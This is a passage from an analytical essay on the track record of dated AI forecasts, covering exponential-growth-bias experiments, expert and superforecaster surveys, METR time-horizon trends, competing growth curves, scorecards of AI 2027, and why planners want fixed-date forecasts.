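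Meikle found clear evidence of the bias only when he asked about money. He told 455 people that a one-dollar bank deposit would grow at a fixed annual rate, which differed between groups, and asked them for the balance after 20 and 40 years. In the group given a rate of 10 per cent, 61 per cent of people guessed too low for year 20 and 79 per cent for year 40. In the group given 50 per cent, nearly everyone guessed too low for both years.

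People may also reject a forecast even when the arithmetic is done for them. In another experiment, Meikle divided 802 people into two groups. One group chose how far human intelligence was ahead of or behind that of computers, and how fast computers were improving. The other answered the same questions with chimpanzees in place of humans. He then showed everyone what their own two answers implied for 50 years' time. People who had compared computers with humans agreed with the result slightly less than those who had compared them with chimpanzees (4.29 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale). The gap was wider among those who had chosen growth of at least 50 per cent a year (4.31 against 4.89). Meikle attributes this to wishful thinking, since most people would rather not be overtaken by computers. Presenting forecasts in a clearer format would do little to counter wishful thinking.

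Meikle and Bonner later published work on the same two biases under the title *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024) quotes Meikle explaining the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times and becomes more than $184 billion. The correct figure is $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

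No published experiment seems to have asked people to extend a series of AI results by one, three and five years, and none seems to have tested professional AI forecasters for the bias. The closest thing for experts is a difference in question wording in AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. Neither question included a growth rate, so the answers can't show whether AI researchers misjudge compounding.

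## How dated forecasts of AI have turned out

Published forecasts test AI forecasters more directly than these experiments do, and many have now reached their target dates. In October 2026 Todd compared his own forecasts with what had happened. In August 2025 he had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute collects monthly forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

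Todd's biggest misses were on benchmarks. He says he forecast a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but models had reached 94 per cent by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, he forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53 per cent at the end of 2025. Superforecasters underestimated revenue too. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

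### Todd's figures and LEAP's reports

LEAP's reports also show that forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but some of the gaps may be smaller than Todd suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes the FrontierMath question, which asked for the best score by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, but not 2026. The median expert answered 31, 55 and 75 per cent. Todd may have given his forecast of 32 per cent for the end of 2025 rather than 2026. He says he was more optimistic than most, which would not be true of 32 per cent for the end of 2026, when a straight line between the experts' answers gives 43 per cent. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, so if Todd has the year wrong, he missed by only 8 percentage points.

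The benchmark has changed since the panel answered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Part of the rise to 94 per cent may therefore come from correct answers that the old version would have marked wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 33 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, well below Todd's 53. The two scores may come from different problems, since the set changes over time. The test also had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem was worth nearly seven points. Even on the lower score, the experts were far too cautious. In late 2025 their median forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 per cent by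 the time the Institute published their answers.

Forecasts of METR's task horizon at 80 per cent success went out of date almost as fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest such horizon was an hour and a half. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May (Todd says April), three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track.

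### Todd's explanation

Todd gives two main reasons for his low forecasts. The first is that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. This was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, but the midpoint would be wrong whichever trend continued, and progress stayed on the faster one. He also says he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

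His other mistake was to judge benchmark gains in percentage points, so he treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as no bigger than one from 10 to 12. So by his own account, he made much the same mistake as the students and volunteers in the psychology experiments, despite his experience in writing about AI forecasting.

Todd worked out both reasons after seeing the results, and another forecaster with the same record might have blamed something else. The record is also short, with three of his formal forecasts inside his intervals and two much too low. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has forecast more accurately since, but few of his later forecasts have come due.

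### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that AI Digest, the publisher of a newsletter on AI, opened around the start of 2025. It asked for values at the end of that year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
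|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
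| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, the higher one dates from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which came while people were still answering. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 per cent too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was nearly perfect partly because it combined both groups.

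Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). In February 2025 the median of its 15 forecasters was 65.7 per cent, 25 points too high. A month later the median had fallen to 43.4 per cent, according to a list beside Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. On the MATH question, which concerns competition mathematics, the median forecast for 2023 was also too high, at 76.3 per cent against a result of 69.6.

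Half of AI Digest's forecasters expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was more inclined than most to forecast large gains. But those who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later had similar scores.

The choice of questions affects all these comparisons. People who write forecasting questions tend to pick benchmarks that current models fail but later models might pass, and AI companies work to raise their scores on the best-known benchmarks. Forecasters who look too cautious on these benchmarks might have done better on a random sample of tasks AI couldn't yet do.

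### Forecasts made in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, four of these concerned AI's results on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

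The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 600,000. The actual amount was 10,000. So a general reluctance to expect fast technical change can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. This result covers all 38 questions, many of them about rare events or quantities that change slowly, so it is weak evidence for extrapolating AI progress. The four AI results also all depended on the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, so a forecaster who missed that was likely to be wrong on all four.

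AI's progress in mathematics has continued to surprise forecasters. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, though formal validation could take several years.

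### Forecasts that expected too much

By contrast, people who made bold public claims about AI have mostly expected too much of it. The blogger jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year, judged eleven about 2025. Eight overestimated progress, one underestimated it, one was right and one was partly right. One of the eight predicted a score of 75 per cent on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was 37.2 per cent. Another predicted that a single AI agent product would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. As jessicata points out, people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make notable short-term predictions about it, so these eleven are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

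Scoring a prediction as true or false also hides how far off it was. One of the eight gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. If OpenAI's solution holds up, that forecast was about nine months early, while the researchers' median of 2054 was nearly three decades late.

Todd similarly thinks that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what company leaders promised in six would have done quite well. Anthropic's boldest forecast is still unresolved: it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 per cent.

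In a September 2025 essay, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser criticised people who extend AI progress in a straight line, and forecast, among other things, that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. At 50 per cent success, he was right months early by METR's March figure for Claude Opus 4.6, but not if the public tasks are excluded. At 80 per cent success, METR's May figure of 3 hours 6 minutes was well short of eight hours. Schrittwieser did not specify a success rate, so his supporters and critics can both cite these results.

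*AI 2027* has been graded in the most detail, though by its own authors. In the scenario, coding agents score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the best score as 82 per cent in late September, and Epoch AI's year-end figure was 80.9 per cent. Across all the quantities that the authors could measure for 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

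In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The group had also changed what it counted, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI progress sped up. For instance, it dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and began to make separate estimates of how much publicly available AI and the companies' internal AI speed up software research. This speed-up is well behind the other measures, partly because the group now thinks it was smaller at the start than the scenario assumed. According to the blog Second Thoughts, it is the most important part of the forecast, in which case the average overstates the pace.

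These grades affect the group's later forecasts. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), this would arrive in 2028 at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in mid-2027 at 75 per cent. The scenario described the year the group thought most likely, but the group's median forecast was later. Events were therefore likely to run somewhat behind the scenario, which makes a pace of 75 per cent a milder failure than it sounds.

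*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) follows several forecasters with good track records. In 2025, Todd was the only one to move his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

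### Revenue, jobs and politics

Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This was easier to forecast than a benchmark score because national output and employment usually change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that predicted no change did well for much the same reason.

Revenue is also an economic measure, but forecasters kept underestimating it. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was about half the actual figure for 2025. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that used an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true value for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting value, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. *AI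 2027*, which most readers considered aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

A bad starting value may also explain why LEAP's forecasts of AI use at work were too low. Todd says that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. But LEAP had told them that the share in late 2024 was 2 per cent, which a later version of the same research revised to about 4.1 per cent. If the 5.7 per cent uses the revised method, the share rose by only about two-fifths, whereas the panel had expected it to double.

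AI forecasters have mostly overestimated how much AI would affect politics and public opinion. AI Digest's respondents thought 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. The AI Futures Project says its largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although it now doubts that it chose a good measure. *AI 2027* also depicted China bringing its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

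Nardo finds the same division in Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", written in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then develop into agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He wrongly predicted that AI propaganda would surge, that AI would change people's political views, and that the internet would split into separate ideological versions. Nardo argues that technical forecasters succeeded by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that no such graph can show whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI.

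The division is less clear when dates count too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022, so his political forecast was closer in timing than his technical one.

Political decisions can also change how fast AI improves, for example by cutting off the supply of chips. A forecaster who extends a capability trend by five years is therefore assuming something about politics, even without saying so.

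### Does the error grow with the forecast horizon?

The FrontierMath question gives the most direct evidence because the same experts forecast the best score for three dates. They made their forecasts in mid-2025, about five months, two and a half years and five and a half years before those dates. The best score has already passed all three median forecasts.

| Forecast for | Median expert | Best score so far | How early models reached the forecast score |
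|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 40% by that date | Less than two months |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 | At least 15 months |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | At least 4 years 3 months |

Measured in time, the error grew steeply with the length of the forecast. In percentage points, it is 9 for the end of 2025, at least 39 for 2027 and at least 19 for 2030. The 2030 forecast looks better than the 2027 one only because the benchmark's maximum score limits the 2030 error to 25 points.

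This is only one benchmark, and its makers corrected it partway through. The three errors also aren't independent, because the jump in scores during 2026 exceeded the forecasts for both 2027 and 2030. If the jump had been smaller, the 2027 forecast could have been nearly right and the 2030 forecast could still be open.

Comparing groups of forecasters doesn't show whether shorter forecasts are more accurate. AI Digest's respondents did well on benchmarks one year ahead, and the tournament's superforecasters did badly up to three years ahead. But AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and expected fast progress, so the difference may come from who was forecasting. Short forecasts have also failed badly. LEAP's experts forecast METR's 80 per cent horizon less than nine months ahead, and a new model nearly reached their figure before the survey closed.

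Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario shows that a five-year technical forecast can succeed, but people pay attention to it now because it succeeded. A fair test would include the forgotten scenarios that other people wrote at the same time. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can compare the same people's forecasts at about three and eight years.

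## Whether AI progress follows an exponential, and for how long

Extrapolating AI progress exponentially works only if progress is exponential and stays so until the date being forecast. Forecasters who underestimated AI often blame linear extrapolation, and the usual remedy is to assume exponential growth instead.

METR's evidence for an exponential is that the logarithms of models' task horizons, plotted against release date, fit a straight line. METR estimates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the exponential is a finding rather than an assumption of the method, as Fithian notes. According to Ge and colleagues, METR reported that the line accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithms.

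On a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same whether the horizon is two seconds or two hours, so the trend line has to fit GPT-2 in 2019 as well as the newest models. If a forecaster measures errors in minutes instead, the fit depends mostly on the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the original estimates for GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025 (173 minutes). A 10 per cent error on the newer model is 17 minutes, about three times GPT-4's horizon.

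### Fitting an S-curve to the same data

Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, minimising the error in the horizons themselves, not in their logarithms. Their curve inflects on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but reported an inflection far in the future. The two teams probably disagree largely because they treated errors differently.

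A logistic S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If the inflection point fell between those releases, the curve would level off at roughly four hours.

Ge and colleagues also explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI introduced it with o1-preview in September 2024. Assuming both parts follow S-curves, they estimate from the data that the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Because the parts multiply, a new technology can keep the horizon growing while an older one levels off. On this view, exponential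 growth continues only if another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time. Ge and colleagues leave others to judge whether one will.

This model assumes that progress will level off, because any product of S-curves must eventually flatten unless someone adds a new curve. The data can only suggest when that will happen.

Ge and colleagues compare how closely each curve fits the 15 models:

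| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base ability times reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base ability times reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 |
| Base ability times reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

These errors are weak evidence about which curve is right, because Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same models they had used to fit it. Such a test favors curves with more adjustable parameters. METR's exponential has two, the single S-curve three, and the product of two S-curves six. The single S-curve is also the only one chosen to minimize this error. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair, and the last row of the table shows how unfair it is. The product of two exponentials becomes METR's curve when the boost from reasoning is zero, so its error could not exceed that of METR's curve if both were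 fitted to minimize this error, yet it is more than eight times as large.

The date when the curves separate matters most for one-, three- and five-year forecasts. The product of two S-curves and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, after which the exponential keeps climbing and the product levels off. The single S-curve separates from the exponential sooner, but the gap takes time to become large. One year after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an exponential that doubles every 207 days gives a horizon of about 10 hours, and the single S-curve gives four. After five years, the exponential gives about 1,300 hours, and the single S-curve still gives four. Choosing the wrong curve therefore makes a one-year forecast wrong by a factor of two or three, not much more than the usual error in measuring a single model, and a five-year forecast wrong by a factor of about 300.

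The online reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion with METR's newer set of tasks. It finds that four different shapes for the growth of AI ability fit the data about equally well. One is equivalent to exponential growth in the horizon, and gives average dates of September 2028 for a one-month horizon and July 2032 for a 125-year horizon. A shape that bends upwards gives November 2027 and December 2029. With an S-curve, models almost never reach either milestone. A METR researcher replied that only the exponential and a slightly faster curve were likely to fit the whole record since 2019. But when the reanalysis added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

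### What later models showed

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the Wharton team in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential ends but sees no reason to assume that this one is ending now. His examples include repeated United Nations forecasts that birth rates would stop falling, and repeated forecasts that solar power would stop growing. He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. He also gives an example of a trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since engineers and governments lost the incentive to beat it.

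Alexander then points to a chart comparing the Wharton curve with the next AI model released. METR's figures support him against the single S-curve. In March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours, about three times the S-curve's ceiling. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), published two weeks before the Wharton paper, had already put Claude Opus 4.5 above that ceiling, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. Ge and colleagues did not include that model, but it could not have ruled out their curve, because its interval ran from under two hours to over 20.

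The 12-hour figure is also uncertain, but probably not by enough to reconcile it with the S-curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists several reasonable changes that would lower it. Leaving out the public tasks reduces it to just over seven hours. Other ways of relating success to task length cut recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent, and correcting for errors in estimated task lengths might cut them by 30 per cent, or possibly 60. Any one of these changes would still leave Opus 4.6 above four hours, and only several together would bring it down to the S-curve's ceiling.

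Alexander is less fair when he presents the curve as a prediction by Ge and colleagues at Wharton. They wrote that they did not aim to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Opus 4.6 is also weak evidence for choosing between their product of two S-curves and METR's exponential, because the two gave nearly the same projection for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Its horizon was well above both projections.

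By May 2026, growth in AI time horizons was running well ahead of the old exponential. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, but added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In March none of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours, so it had little evidence to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one. A slowdown after Mythos would therefore be hard to tell apart from a further acceleration using those tasks.

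A test that METR ran on Opus 4.6 shows how fragile the estimates become near this limit. When METR improved the model's results by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply as tasks got longer and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

Longer tasks would raise the limit but might change the trend. Fithian sees no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length as it has so far. If ten-week tasks were only slightly harder for AI than one-week tasks, a small gain in ability would lengthen the horizon sharply.

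### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so it is less exposed to the limits of any one set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

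The AI Futures Project considers steady growth in this index comparable to exponential growth in the task horizon. If so, two exponentials fit Epoch AI's figures better than one, with slower growth until early 2024 and faster growth since. The figures show neither a levelling-off nor a further acceleration by September 2026.

The faster rate may still be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that share can't keep growing at the same rate once it is large. Later results can test this argument because it gives a cause and a rough date for the slowdown. By September 2026, Epoch AI's index showed little sign of a slowdown.

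### How much longer a trend should last

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. He suggests Lindy's law for forecasters who know only the trend's age. Under this rule, a trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule assumes that people observe a trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being no more than half over, and so of lasting at least another seven years. In general, a trend that is T years old lasts at least t more years with probability T/(T + t).

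Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gets a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two years. The same formula gives the chance that the trend lasts through each preset forecast date, and it depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Trend began in | 1 more year | 3 more years | 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| 2019 | 88% | 70% | 58% |
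| 2024 | 67% | 40% | 29% |

Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible starting date. The last row treats the faster growth since 2024 as a separate trend, as Epoch AI's figures suggest. On that basis, the recent rate has only a 29 per cent chance of lasting through a five-year forecast. The rule does not determine which starting date is right.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People started asking how long AI progress would last because it had become dramatic, and a trend may attract the most attention shortly before it ends. Besides, we know more about the trend than its age, which is all the rule uses. Alexander himself says that forecasters who study data centres and their costs expect the current growth in computing power to continue for another few years. Anyone who accepts that forecast should use it instead of the trend's age.

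Alexander uses the rule to argue against people who expect AI progress to level off, but it gives the chance of any change in the trend, including an acceleration. Even with his starting date, the rule gives a 42 per cent chance that the growth law changes within five years, which lends considerable support to critics of five-year forecasts.

### Growth faster than exponential

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The model gave a 45 per cent weight to growth faster than exponential. In that version, the horizon at 80 per cent success started at 15 minutes in 2025 and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last.

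Those times add up to 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) months. The sum never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings it includes, so the horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start. Early on, the curve is hard to tell from an ordinary exponential. After one year it gives a horizon of 115 minutes, against 95 minutes if every doubling takes 4.5 months. After three years the figures are about 9,900 hours and 64 hours. After five years the faster curve no longer gives a number.

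On AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve, the date at which the time horizon becomes infinite does not depend on where the horizon starts. The computational physicist and blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, considered this a sign that the curve was badly chosen. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points and could hardly tell them apart, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

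AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is, not on the date. This answers the objection about starting from a horizon of nanoseconds, but the forecast still depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, for which there is little evidence. At 10 per cent, the horizon would become infinite after 45 months. At 8 per cent it would take 56 months, and at 5 per cent it would take 90.

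The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the data, and bases its case mainly on two other arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. The second is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. titotal doubts the second argument because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

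The argument about infinity concerns where the curve ends, so even if it is correct, it does not establish when growth starts to speed up. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, guesses that the effect becomes substantial once horizons reach weeks or months. Forecasters choosing a curve in 2025 could not check that guess against METR's data because no model had come close to such horizons.

After the AI Futures Project corrected errors found by titotal and another critic and made a few improvements of its own, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. But the group now thinks it should have given more weight to faster-than-exponential growth.

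### What a trend line leaves out

All these curves extend abilities that AI already has to a measurable degree. Erdil argues that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it can't yet do, so there is no trend to extend. He cites an influential 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who judged which jobs computers could take over partly by asking whether a programmer could write rules for every situation. Within a decade, AI was learning tasks without anyone writing rules for them.

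For such tasks, Erdil would start from the human brain, which can do them with a certain amount of computing power and experience. He thinks AI companies already have enough of both for most tasks and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. He estimates how much computing power it might take to find one, and from that gets a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He halves this to allow for mistakes in his reasoning, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10 per cent. He had to assume that the computing power required was equally likely to be of any order of magnitude up to an enormous limit based on evolution. His forecast therefore has much weaker support than METR's line, though METR's line can't be used to forecast a task on which every model scores zero.

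Even if a trend continues exactly as expected, people may not learn what they want to know from it. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity can follow a straight line on a graph for years, but nobody can say what value will make a model good at chess until someone builds the model and finds out.

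METR's task horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time, but it corresponds only loosely to real work. METR reports that in OpenAI's tests on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether AI could do it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. METR's own tasks must be ones a computer can mark. AI companies can train their models on such tasks, so the results tend to overstate AI's abilities. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many of the tasks are so unrealistic that even the much shorter horizons at 80 per cent success are easy to overinterpret.

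The two main forecasters behind the *AI 2027* timeline model disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and the other chose a month and a half. titotal calculated that METR's ordinary exponential reaches the shorter horizon in 2031 and the longer one in 2035. Forecasters who agree about METR's data and the shape of the curve could therefore still disagree by four years about when a superhuman coder will arrive.

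## Why people and institutions want fixed-date forecasts

People keep asking for dated forecasts, sometimes even after learning that the forecasts are no good. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a weather forecaster during the Second World War, when some of his colleagues had to predict the weather for the following month. Statisticians in the group found these forecasts no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. As Arrow remembered the reply, the Commanding General knew that the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". Arrow tells the story in an essay in M. Szenberg's *Eminent Economists*, and the blog post *Lars Syll — Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (2014) reprints the passage.

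The general had a point, since an army has to fix dates whether or not anyone can predict the weather. But a forecast no better than chance can't help anyone choose between dates. At most, it could have helped units coordinate by giving them all the same assumption to work from. People may likewise want dated forecasts of AI to help them plan, coordinate with others, hold forecasters to account or feel less uncertain, and a forecast that fails at one of these may still help with another.

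### Planning

People have to make some decisions before better information is available. A columnist in the Croatian business magazine Lider complains that managers now say they write scenarios instead of plans (*Opasni trend menadžerskog bježanja od strateških odluka*, or "the dangerous trend of managers running away from strategic decisions"). They typically write three short-term scenarios (ordinary, optimistic and pessimistic), then adjust as they go. The columnist expects firms with written three- to five-year plans to survive more often, but offers no figures.

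The column's argument about machinery is stronger. A new production line arrives a year or two after the firm signs the contract and pays an advance. If the short-term outlook worsens before then, the firm can't easily cancel. Short-term scenarios may help it set prices or choose suppliers, but they don't help it decide whether to order the line. Managers who wait a year or two are also betting that the outlook will become clearer. These are good reasons to look further ahead, but they don't show that the firm needs a single forecast, because a scenario can cover five years too.

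Lawmakers also need dates. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin in December 2027 and August 2028, and companies have to budget for them in advance. But lawmakers set these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts, and a company can meet them without knowing how capable AI will be by then.

How much a planner gains from a long-range forecast depends on how easily the plan can change. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) models a decision-maker who does best when activities match current conditions, which keep changing. Adjusting costs money, and one large change costs more than several small ones, so early warning is valuable. Each period, the decision-maker receives new forecasts for all future periods, and the accuracy of each forecast depends only on how far ahead it is. The paper calculates the value of accuracy at each distance.

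When adjustment costs were low, or the decision-maker cared little about the future, accuracy one period ahead was worth the most. Patient decision-makers with high adjustment costs gained most from accuracy somewhat further ahead, but under a wide range of assumptions, accuracy one or two periods ahead was still the most valuable. Millner and Heyen found something similar in 45 years of Atlantic hurricane path forecasts. The longest-range forecasts had improved the most, yet for many decision-makers most of the added value came from smaller improvements at short and medium range.

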